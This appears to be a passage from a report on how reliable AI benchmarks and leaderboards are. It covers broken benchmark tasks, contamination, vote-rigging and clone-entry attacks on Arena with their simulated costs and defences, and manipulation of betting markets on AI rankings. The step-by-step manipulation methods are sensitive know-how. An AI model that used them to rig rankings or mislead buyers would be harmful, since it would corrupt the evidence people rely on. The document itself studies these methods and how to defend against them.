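OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. By these estimates, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored between 66% and 73%, so at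 least about 8 points of the top score, and perhaps 14 or more, came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, so faults in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them.

### How researchers detect contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. It can happen by accident, because labs train on enormous amounts of web text and people discuss benchmarks online. Asking a model to recite a test, as OpenAI did, can reveal that it saw the test during training. Measuring how much this raised its score requires comparing its scores on questions it may have seen with its scores on questions it can't have seen.

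Riddell, Ni and Cohan studied two older coding benchmarks in 2024. According to Ganhotra, they found that models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the questions most similar to common training data than on the least similar ones. Some of that gap may be harmless, because familiar kinds of problems are often easier.

A cleaner method is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and kept them private. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, while the leading models' scores barely changed. Accuracy tended to fall further for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions word for word, which is consistent with their having memorised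 some of them.

A model may score lower on a new test because the old test was contaminated or because the new questions are harder. If every model drops by the same amount, difficulty is the likely reason. Contamination is more likely when one model drops much further than others that had similar scores on the old test.

### Whether the order of models survives

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had been competing on for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images and found little sign that years of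 competition had made the ranking unreliable.

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop tune-before-test, builds on such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, not for the score they give any one model. Scores depend on details of the test that vary between datasets, but the ranking often stays the same.

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Ordinary mistakes in a benchmark may therefore distort its rankings less than one would expect from their number.

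This argument is good news for readers looking for strong models, but it has limits. Most of the ImageNet models had trained on the same images, while today's labs choose their own training data. In the model of stakes and gaming ability, gaming changes the order only when it is unequal, and the same applies to contamination. Hardt's work on language models addresses this problem through tune-before-test, which gives every model the same preparation. A broadly stable order can also hide a change in first place, the position that labs advertise. On the AIME, giving only one side 64 tries changed the winner.

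### Intent and frequency

The same misleading score can result from deception, carelessness or an honest disagreement about method. In 2026 the coding company Cursor and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 without a score on Cursor's benchmark. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an unfair advantage. If Cursor had published the score and an outsider had found the code later, the accident might have looked like cheating.

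For the same launch, Grok 4.5's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE differed depending on who ran the test. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists 62% for a version that the model's provider ran and 53% for a neutral version. The versions themselves also differ, so the nine-point gap does not measure bias.

Case reports can't show how common such conduct is, because people write about surprising results from famous labs and rarely about accurate tables. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes an exception from August 2026. Its writer expected cherry-picking in xAI's table for Grok 4.6 but found that competitors held seven of the ten best scores. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google's researchers likewise published *Humanity's First Exam* although a rival's model led it with 92.4%. These cases don't show how often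 labs are candid, but they do show that a collection of scandals is a biased sample.

In October 2026 the AI developer VIDRAFT examined 1,108 results on 44 official leaderboards at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face can mark a result as verified if the test ran on its own servers. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that none of the results had this mark. The missing mark doesn't mean the scores are false. VIDRAFT, which led 11 of the leaderboards, included itself in its criticism. Its score of 100% on AIME 2026 came from majority voting over 16 tries, and its average on single tries was 98.75%.

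### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail, a record of how people checked the benchmark and what they found. The audit trail would list the unstated requirements that tests impose, describe the checks for leaked questions, and give a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. The rule would also cover labs' internal tests.

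Labels showing whether each task in SWE-bench Verified was sound would have let a buyer compare a model's score on all 500 tasks with its score on the sound ones. OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits but not a label for every task, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking on the tasks that passed.

The documentation would have to cover how the test was run as well as the quality of the questions. In the Grok 3 case, the AIME problems were sound, but readers needed to know how many tries each model got and what tools and computing power it used. Even then, a lab could run a test ten times under different settings and document only the best run. An independent tester who fixes the settings in advance is a better defence against that.

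Auditing also takes a lot of work. Six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, which makes at least 828 reviews for about a quarter of one benchmark. AI agents can now do much of this work, and in OpenAI's second audit they were slightly more lenient than the engineers. Publishing the details of a private test could leak its questions, but an outside auditor could examine the test in confidence and publish only the results.

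Getting labs to comply may be the hardest part. On Hugging Face, where notes on method are optional, 16 of the 44 first-place results had none. Labs have more reason to keep a record of their methods if large customers refuse to consider scores without one, or if leaderboard publishers leave those scores out. The disclosure also has to appear where people will see it. xAI and Meta both described their methods in their announcements, but many readers still took away only the rank.

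## Simulated attacks on leaderboards and tests of defences

Anyone who wants to change a rank on Arena has to influence the votes or the list of models. To estimate how much someone could change the ranking, researchers have added or removed votes in data published by Arena and recalculated the results. These simulations show what is possible, but they don't show whether anyone has done it.

### Why votes on other models matter

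In the Bradley–Terry model, beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one, so a vote between two models can change a third model's rank. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates and give each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, both methods rank the models by total wins. Arena's pairs have unequal numbers of votes, so the two rankings match only approximately there.

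Suppose 100 people compare models A, B and C, and each votes on every pair. They all consider C the worst, and B beats A by 51 votes to 49. Three of A's supporters then change their votes to favour C over B, although they still think B is better.

| Comparison | Honest votes | After three people switch |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 49–51 | 49–51 |
| A against C | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 97–3 |
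| Total wins | B 151, A 149, C 0 | A 149, B 148, C 3 |

A takes first place even though none of its own results changed and it still loses to B.

Entering another model can have the same effect. Suppose a leaderboard contains only A and B, and B leads by 51 votes to 49. Someone then enters a model C that resembles A but is slightly worse. A's 49 supporters rank A first, C second and B last, while B's 51 supporters rank B first, A second and C last. If everyone votes honestly on every pair, A gets 149 wins, B 102 and C 49, so A overtakes B.

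### How far the attacks moved models

Fleisig and colleagues tested three attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Limit in the test | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Casts false votes, including on other models | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that hurts rivals | 10 copies | 15 places |
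| Strategic prompting | Asks questions that suit the model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting | Combines the two | Both limits | 45 places |

With strategic voting, 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten places and eight reached the top five. The voter has to know which models wrote the answers, but hiding the models' names does little to prevent this. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which Arena's Angelopoulos and Chiang co-wrote, reports that simple software recognised a chosen model's answers about 95% of the time. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (Naseh, Suri and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models may be even easier to identify from their output than text models.

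Strategic nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places, though one model jumped from 19th to fourth. The test assumed that an attacker could enter ten exact copies of whichever model helped most. That would be difficult for a lab if the model belonged to a rival that kept it private.

Strategic prompting can raise a model's rank without false votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask questions in Hungarian and honestly choose the better answer. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The simulation probably overstates such gains, because it added copies of existing votes and included languages with as few as 20 comparisons. If a model had been lucky in those comparisons, copying the votes repeated its luck, whereas new questions would have averaged it out. Consistent with this, gains tended to be larger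 when a model's best language had few comparisons.

The 45-place gain is also exceptional. Only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined attack.

Strategic voting raised a model's rank most when many rivals scored slightly above it. Scores are this close across much of the top of Arena's leaderboard.

### Clones as lottery tickets

Hays and colleagues study a simpler case, in which a lab enters clones of its own model. All the clones appear in the public table, unlike the unreleased versions that labs test privately. Each clone collects its own votes, so luck affects each score separately, and every extra clone gives the lab another chance of a high rank. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.

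If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. A lab that enters two copies while the others enter one has two chances in 11, or 18%. With five copies its chance is 36%, and with ten it is 53%.

A clone also competes against every other model, which can help or hurt the lab, but this effect shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow. Hays and colleagues prove that once both numbers are large enough, an extra clone benefits any lab whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the lab cares about. The proof already assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a more accurate statistical model of voters would not remove the problem, which comes from chance.

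To measure the gains, they treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Adding one clone raised the best rank of some models by seven places or more. The largest gains were on specialised tables, such as the one for coding, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. Gains on the main text table were much smaller because it had more votes. The leading models also gained little, since a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most.

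### How many votes an attack needs

Estimates of how many votes it takes to change a ranking range from two to hundreds of thousands, largely because researchers have measured different things.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure: removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The two votes were losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them moved it into first place.

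Upsets like these have a large effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

An attacker could not have used this method, because it requires deleting other people's votes. It shows that the top two models were almost tied, and a near-tie can produce a misleading winner without an attack. The same test on 109,892 professional basketball games needed only 17 removals. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much sturdier, needing 92 removals out of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also had only six models, which made a near-tie less likely.

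Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, report that hundreds of false votes among 1.7 million can improve a model's rank. That may be enough to pass a rival with nearly the same score. Their main tests added 20,000 votes, which raised a group of models by about ten places on average, from roughly 92nd to 82nd. An attacker who voted only when the favoured model appeared gained about four places.

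| Source | Votes in the data | Change in rank | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 57,477 | Second place to first | 2 removed |
| *Leaderboard Hacking* | About 100,000 | Up two or three places | Under 2,000 added |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | About 1.7 million | Fifth place to first | 3,127 added |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | Up about 10 places | 20,000 added |

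To cast those 3,127 votes, the attacker in that simulation had to view about 206,000 comparisons, because it voted only on those that seemed to include the chosen model, about one in 65. The number of comparisons viewed matters more for defence than the number of votes, because Arena can count and limit how many comparisons each person requests.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. If moving up two or three places takes 2% of the total, an attacker would need 100,000 false votes on a leaderboard with five million votes, and 184,000 on Arena, which had 9.2 million in November 2026. These are rough estimates, because the largest leaderboard they simulated had about 200,000 votes.

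A new model's score can be shifted with fewer votes than these totals suggest. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes and has won half of them. Another 100 votes in its favour would raise its score by about 17 points, nearly the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026. Once the model had 20,000 honest votes, the same 100 would add less than two points. The effect of an attack could therefore fade within weeks, after the inflated rank had already made headlines at launch.

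### Rigging a table of tests

A lab can rig a leaderboard based on test scores rather than votes by training its model on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a lab would have to train on to put its model first, assuming the model then got a perfect score on each one. They used results for 22 models on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

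| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten (mean win rate) | 44.5 | 22 |

An average score is easy to rig because a very large gain on one task counts in full. Under mean win rate, a model gets no credit for raising its score on a task where it already beats every rival.

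The median model is far from first place, and labs near the top have more reason to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could finish first by average score after training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only one could, and it must be the model already in first place, since that model needs no training.

Without ties, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, so the rule that best resists training on the test can also be exploited by adding clones of a model. The HELM project, which supplied the MMLU results, chose average scores over mean win rate for a newer benchmark in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

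Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every benchmark. This offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem for both real benchmarks with standard software.

Keeping the test answers secret prevents direct training on them, but competitors can still learn from their scores if they submit many times. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. In their simulated attack, scores on a conventional leaderboard quickly inflated as submissions accumulated, while those on the Ladder stayed close to true performance. On real entries from a contest where little gaming had occurred, the two methods gave very similar rankings. The simplest version of the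 Ladder requires each team to use only one account.

### Defences against clones

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each lab must rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher in the votes than one its lab ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers the higher score to match the other.

Suppose a lab enters two identical copies of a model, each with a true score of 1,500, and lists Copy 1 first. By chance, one copy scores 1,510 and the other 1,490.

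| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Lab's best score now | Best score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 is lucky | 1,510 | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| Copy 2 is lucky | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,490 |
| Average | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,510 | 1,500 |

The second copy gives the lab no advantage on average, because the lab can't know in advance which copy will be lucky. The leaderboard's operators don't have to identify clones, which would be hard when labs keep their models private.

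In simulations, the rule reduced the average gain from cloning to about zero, though a few models still gained up to two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate unless labs were very bad at ranking their own models.

A lab may have reason to rank its models dishonestly. If its best model is private and its second-best is open, bad luck for the private model would also lower the open one, perhaps out of first place among open models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each table, which removes this incentive. Another version ignores the lab's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models. Neither version fully prevents a lab from adding clones one after another and changing its ranking after seeing how each had done.

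Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence, based on a variant of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Their version, harmonic weighting, gives more weight to wins by models that beat most of their rivals. At one setting, it cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain from 2.74 places to 2.81. A weaker setting cut the largest gain to ten places and the average to 2.63. Full strength raised the average to 4.39.

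Under the election method behind harmonic weighting, model A would still have beaten model B in the earlier example after C entered, by 74.5 points to 67.3, but its lead would have been proportionally much smaller. Elections in two Pacific countries offer some further support for the method. Researchers found that strategic voting and nomination worked in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but seemed far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

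Neither defence deals with strategic prompting. A leaderboard could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian questions would count no more than a few. But each vote in a rare language would then count much more than a vote in English, which would give attackers a new target.

### Defences against false votes

Arena already used bot detection and limits on activity when *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, and was adding logins and tests to distinguish people from software. The paper measures such defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. It estimates that an attack without defences in place would cost about $440, mostly for software to recognise the chosen model. A rule against reusing prompts would add about $2.20 per comparison, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 comparisons needed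 to move the fifth-placed model to first. That would deter most individuals, but a large lab could afford it. A lab promoting its own model might pay much less, because it can recognise that model's answers more easily than an outsider.

Logins help most when Arena also limits the number of comparisons per account. With a limit of 50, the same attack would need 4,120 accounts. But some honest visitors may leave or behave differently if they have to identify themselves.

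Arena can also look for suspicious voting. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed about 80% of the gain from a crude attack. Attackers who imitate ordinary voters most of the time are much harder to catch. Arena could respond by discarding votes that contradict a strong expectation about the result, whoever cast them. In the strictest test, this reduced the best attacks' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. It would also discard honest votes for unexpected winners, making strong models look further ahead of weak ones than they are.

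### Bands instead of ranks

A leaderboard could put models in the same band when it can't reliably tell them apart. Hays and colleagues mention this option but do not test it. Arena did not allow tied ranks in early 2026, when they wrote their paper.

If a leaderboard grouped models into bands, a few false votes would not help a model in the middle of a band, but they could lift one just below a boundary into the next band. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in ranks based on margins of error, which work much like bands. On some leaderboards, after a small share of votes was removed, the leader no longer held first place alone.

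Bands would reflect the evidence more accurately, which is a good reason to use them even if attackers can still exploit the boundaries. Arena might be reluctant to adopt them, since a five-way tie makes a weaker headline than a single winner. If Arena still published the scores, journalists could also ignore the bands and rank the models by score.

### Evidence of real manipulation

There is little public evidence that anyone has rigged Arena's votes. In January 2025, Arena stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it knew of no attempts to do so. Arena was not yet a company then, and its rankings were worth less to labs. It also had an interest in saying so, and it could easily have missed an attacker who imitated ordinary voters.

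An anonymous Reddit user has since claimed to have moved Arena's ranking to profit from bets. The claim is weak evidence because it is anonymous, and outsiders can't check it without Arena's records of who cast which votes. Arena could let an independent auditor search those records for groups of accounts that favour one model far more than other voters do, especially in the days after a model's launch or just before a large bet settles.

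## Experiments and trading records from prediction markets

Bets on AI rankings give people outside the labs a reason to manipulate them. A trader might push up a lab's odds so that journalists report it as the favourite, or interfere with the leaderboard that decides the bet. Field experiments and public trading records provide fairly good evidence of how easily traders can move odds, but there is much less evidence on interference with leaderboards.

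### Contracts on the best AI model

According to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, Polymarket's "best AI model" contract for January 2026 paid out on "the company which owns the model which has the highest arena score". Only the leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 January counted, so a company that had led all month but slipped to second that morning would have lost. A tie would have gone to the company earlier in the alphabet, so Anthropic would have beaten Google.

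The January contract used Arena's scores with style control off, whereas Arena's default ranking has it on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that Polymarket also offered a contract on the default ranking for December 2025, so contracts on the "best" model can pay out on different companies on the same day. The contract for the end of 2026 again leaves style control off. According to Struct, it breaks ties by unrounded score and then alphabetically.

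Kalshi's contract on LiveBench's coding average settles at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, and later corrections to the table don't count. 商傳媒 reported that the contract covers nine named companies, and that all nine bets lose if any other company comes first. The expert panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. In August the model in fifth place belonged to Abacus.AI, which was not one of the nine.

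Some of the Polymarket contracts attracted a lot of trading, much of it on companies with almost no chance.

| Polymarket contract | Total volume | Volume on one company that ended at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, end of November 2025 | $7.5 million | $2.7 million (Mistral) |
| Second-best model, end of November 2025 | $2.6 million | $874,000 (Z.ai) |
| Best model, end of January 2026 | $29.0 million | $7.5 million (Meituan) |

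The November figures come from Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* and its page on the second-best model. Few people can have expected Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to lead Arena. Some traders may have bet against it at 99 cents or more for a tiny but nearly certain profit. Others may have traded with themselves to inflate the volume. Fortune reported in October 2024 that this practice, known as wash trading, was common on Polymarket. Either way, total volume is a poor guide to how much money is behind the odds on the leading labs.

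Trading in individual contracts can also be very light. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?* lists $1,000 of trading in a day, with xAI's chances at 3%.

### Moving the odds and moving the result

Price manipulation means trading to change the probability a market displays. Outcome manipulation means changing the event, or the source that settles the contract, to win the bet.

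Suppose a trader buys 100,000 shares in a lab at $0.40 each, for $40,000. If the lab is first on Arena at the deciding hour, the shares pay $100,000, a gain of $60,000. If it is second by one point, the trader loses the $40,000. If the true probability is 40%, the bet's expected profit is zero.

If the trader could raise the lab's chance to 70% by casting false votes, the expected profit would be $30,000 before the cost of the votes. That would cover the simulated attack from fifth place to first on an undefended leaderboard, which would cost about $440. It would not cover the same attack if the leaderboard had a rule against reusing prompts, which would raise the cost to about $450,000, although passing a nearly tied rival would cost less.

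The trader would also struggle to buy that many shares at $0.40, because buying raises the price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates that about $8,100 of one-sided trading typically accompanies a five-point move in a technology market. If the price rose evenly at that rate, spending $40,000 would push it from $0.40 to about $0.65 and buy only 78,000 shares. The gain from winning would fall from $60,000 to about $38,000. Small markets limit the profit from rigging a result, even though their odds are easy to move.

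The two kinds of manipulation also call for different behaviour. Someone trying to create a headline wants a visible jump in the price, whereas someone planning to rig the result wants to buy quietly while the shares are still cheap.

Other traders can correct a false price by betting against it, but they have no reason to bet against a rigged leaderboard, because the contract pays according to Arena's table even if the table is wrong. A trader who notices the rigging does better by betting on the rigged result. The market could then forecast the table accurately even though the table misrepresents the models.

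### Experiments with false prices

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They gave some participants an incentive to push the price up, and these participants made higher offers. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. Prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

In 1998, the economist Colin Camerer reported an experiment at racetracks. At these tracks, all bets went into a pool that the winners shared, so the odds depended on how much money was on each horse. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later, to see whether other people would copy them. Rasooly and Rozzi recount in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) that any effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Cancelling a bet removes its direct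 effect on the odds, so the experiment was mainly a test of such copying.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users at the time. Most of its markets used a play currency that people could turn into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to push the probability up or down by five percentage points or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

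Prices moved back towards their old level quite quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. After 60 days they were still higher than they would otherwise have been where the researchers had bet "yes", and lower where they had bet "no". A follow-up in markets with a currency redeemable for US dollars gave broadly similar results.

This evidence is stronger than that from the earlier experiments because random assignment rules out news as the cause, and hundreds of markets can reveal effects too small to see in a handful. It also fits the racetrack result better than it first appears to. Races last minutes, and regular bettors have a good idea of what a horse's odds should be, whereas a question about next year's politics may have no obvious right price.

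Rasooly and Rozzi found that false prices faded faster in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching market on another site. Contracts on Arena have an especially good outside reference because the current scores are public. A false price should be easy to recognise the day before a contract settles. Six months earlier, the current scores are a poor guide to how unreleased models will rank, so a small push to the odds might last much longer.

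The experiment used five-point moves, which probably looked like ordinary changes of opinion. A jump from 10% to 60% would attract more suspicion, so the results don't show that large manipulations last.

### Who gains from a manipulator's bets

Economists have argued that manipulation might even make a market more accurate. When manipulators pay too much for a contract, traders who know its true value can profit by selling to them. The more manipulators lose, the more other people gain by becoming well informed, so manipulators in effect subsidise research.

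Manifold's pricing formula makes the subsidy easy to calculate. An automated trader holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and the probability it displays is

p = n / (n + y)

The market maker holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and adjusts its prices so that y × n stays the same after every trade. Suppose it holds 1,000 shares of each kind, and the true probability is 50%. A manipulator spends 105.5 units of currency on 201 "yes" shares, which raises the displayed probability to 55%. Those shares will pay 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about 5 units. An informed trader can then spend 95.5 units on 201 "no" shares, which returns the probability to 50%. The trader expects to gain about 5 units, all from the manipulator.

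That profit is small compared with the risk. The informed trader loses all 95.5 units half the time, and has to be sure that the right probability is 50%. Someone who thinks it might be 54% has almost no reason to trade. If the contract won't settle for months, the money is also tied up until then.

The argument fails if other traders treat the new price as evidence. They can't tell whether a large buyer is a manipulator or has good information, so it is sensible for them to raise their own estimates a little, and a false price can last as a result. Even when the price is later corrected, manipulators can succeed if a journalist quotes the odds first and the publicity is worth more to them than the money they lose on the trade.

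The subsidy does not protect against outcome manipulation, because a trader who successfully changes the result takes money from better-informed people instead of losing it to them.

### A simulated market with one very large trader

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market to see how long a rich trader with a mistaken view could distort the price. The other simulated traders differ in budget, knowledge and willingness to take risks. In every round each one receives a noisy signal of the truth and updates its estimate by

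new estimate = (1 − s) × signal + s × old estimate

where s is the trader's stubbornness. On average, the error in an estimate shrinks to s times its previous size each round. With s = 0.3, the typical value in the simulation, less than 1% of the error remains after four rounds. With s = 0.9, about 66% remains.

The rich trader moved the price only temporarily. The distortion grew with the trader's share of the market's money and with the size of the mistake, and it lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or followed the price. These results agree with the Manifold experiment on the role of imitation but not on how fully prices recover.

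The simulation may overstate recovery, because its traders keep receiving signals centred on the truth. Traders on Arena contracts get similar signals from the changing table, but only for models already public. A rich trader who moves the price may also be right. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the size of the bet is poor evidence that the trader meant to manipulate the market.

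### When journalists quote the odds

A false price has little public influence if only traders see it. Ibrahim and Zaki's study, published in September 2026, is the first large attempt to link individual trades to news coverage. They collected 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 and 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. They used a language model to help find 1,582 sentences quoting odds, and traced 918 of these to a specific market. In a sample checked by people, 97.6% of the matches were correct, but the check could not measure how many quotations the method had missed.

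The researchers then found 44,976 price moves of at least five percentage points during unusually heavy one-sided trading. For each market, they compared weeks with such moves to ordinary weeks, measuring the share of articles on the market's subject that quoted its odds. They used a share so that a busy week of election news would not count as extra interest in the market.

Journalists quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the three days after a sharp move than in its ordinary weeks. Quotations were still rare, and only about 1.4% of the moves whose cost the researchers could estimate led to one within seven days.

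Ibrahim and Zaki found that a market's prominence, measured by its earlier trading volume, was a much better predictor of quotation than the size of its price move. They had expected the largest moves to attract the most attention. The odds of a quotation were about 84% higher for a market one standard deviation more prominent, but only 17% higher for a price move one standard deviation larger. Journalists seem to quote markets they already know, and the coverage may make those markets even better known.

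The researchers calculated a cost per quoted move by dividing the typical cost of moving a price five points by the share of such moves that journalists quoted within a week. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a move cost about $5,200 and journalists quoted 0.55% of moves. In the most prominent fifth, a move cost about $56,900 and journalists quoted 6.93%. Because the cost and the quotation rate rose by similar proportions, the cost per quoted move stayed between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million in all five groups, though it varied much more by subject.

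| Subject | Typical cost of a five-point move | Share quoted within seven days | Cost divided by share quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | $7,020 | 2.39% | $293,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.20 million |
| Sports | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |

These costs are the sums that usually accompanied a price change, and the researchers could estimate them for only 43% of the contracts they examined. A manipulator would lose less than these sums, because the manipulator still owns the shares. For example, $8,000 of buying might move a technology contract from 40 to 45 cents, at an average price of 42.5 cents. If the price then falls back and the buyer sells at 40 cents, the loss is about $500. If the buyer's own selling pushes the price from 40 to 35 cents, the loss is closer to $1,000.

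### The weak link in technology markets

It therefore takes little money to move prices in technology markets, the group closest to contracts on AI labs. But the link between sharp moves and news coverage was not consistent for these markets. Journalists quoted technology odds about 27% more often after a sharp move in 2024, but about 9% less often in 2025, the year the researchers had set aside to check the earlier results. The link appeared in both years for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency.

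The $1.2 million figure counts every quotation that followed a move, including those that would have appeared anyway. If sharp moves don't make journalists quote technology odds more often, someone could spend that much on such moves and get no extra coverage.

Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the press already covers product launches directly and so needs market odds less. That seems reasonable for a new AI model, since its maker will provide plenty of numbers. But the technology group includes much more than AI rankings, so a stronger effect for a few well-known contracts may not show in the group's results.

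Some outlets report AI odds as news. The Deep View's newsletter item *Prediction markets* reported a 74% chance on Polymarket that Google would have the best model at the end of March. In October 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported a 70% chance for Google, 23% for Anthropic and under 1% for OpenAI. The article treats the odds as a judgement of the companies' technical strength and doesn't mention that such contracts settle on Arena. Two months earlier, experts forecasting LiveBench's coding table had given OpenAI the best chance of any company. The two forecasts were made at different times and about different tables, and a reader who sees only "best AI model" can't tell which abilities the odds concern.

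### Why the study cannot show cause

Ibrahim and Zaki do not claim that price moves cause coverage. A single event, such as a candidate's bad debate, could cause both, as in the early agenda-setting studies. Traders may also learn the news before an article appears.

The researchers compared markets that had moved sharply with similar ones that had not, on the same subject in the same week, and found more quotations for those that had moved. Among the quoted moves with a recorded time, 74% of first quotations came after the move. About a quarter came on the same day and might have preceded it. Excluding same-day quotations reduced the increase from 33% to about 27%. These checks don't rule out an event that affects one contract more than the similar ones.

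A better test would combine their method with Rasooly and Rozzi's by moving prices at random and counting the articles that followed. If journalists normally quoted 1.4% of markets in a week, detecting a one-third increase would require moving prices in about 12,000 markets and leaving as many alone. At the study's typical cost of about $16,500 per move, the researchers would have to place nearly $200 million in bets, which would also give the public false odds.

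News partnerships would be cheaper to study. Kalshi announced agreements with CNN and CNBC in December 2025 and with Fox in March 2026. Polymarket announced an exclusive agreement with Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in January 2026. These agreements put odds directly into news pages and broadcasts, making the odds even easier to report than other ready-made statistics. Researchers could compare how often outlets quoted odds before and after each agreement, using outlets without one as a comparison group.

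Most of the partnerships began after the study's data ended. Of the 630 first quotations whose outlets the researchers could classify, only 17 came from partners of any exchange, and none came from Polymarket's partners. The quotation rates may therefore be out of date, and the cost of getting a false price into the news could now be lower.

### Odds as a focal point

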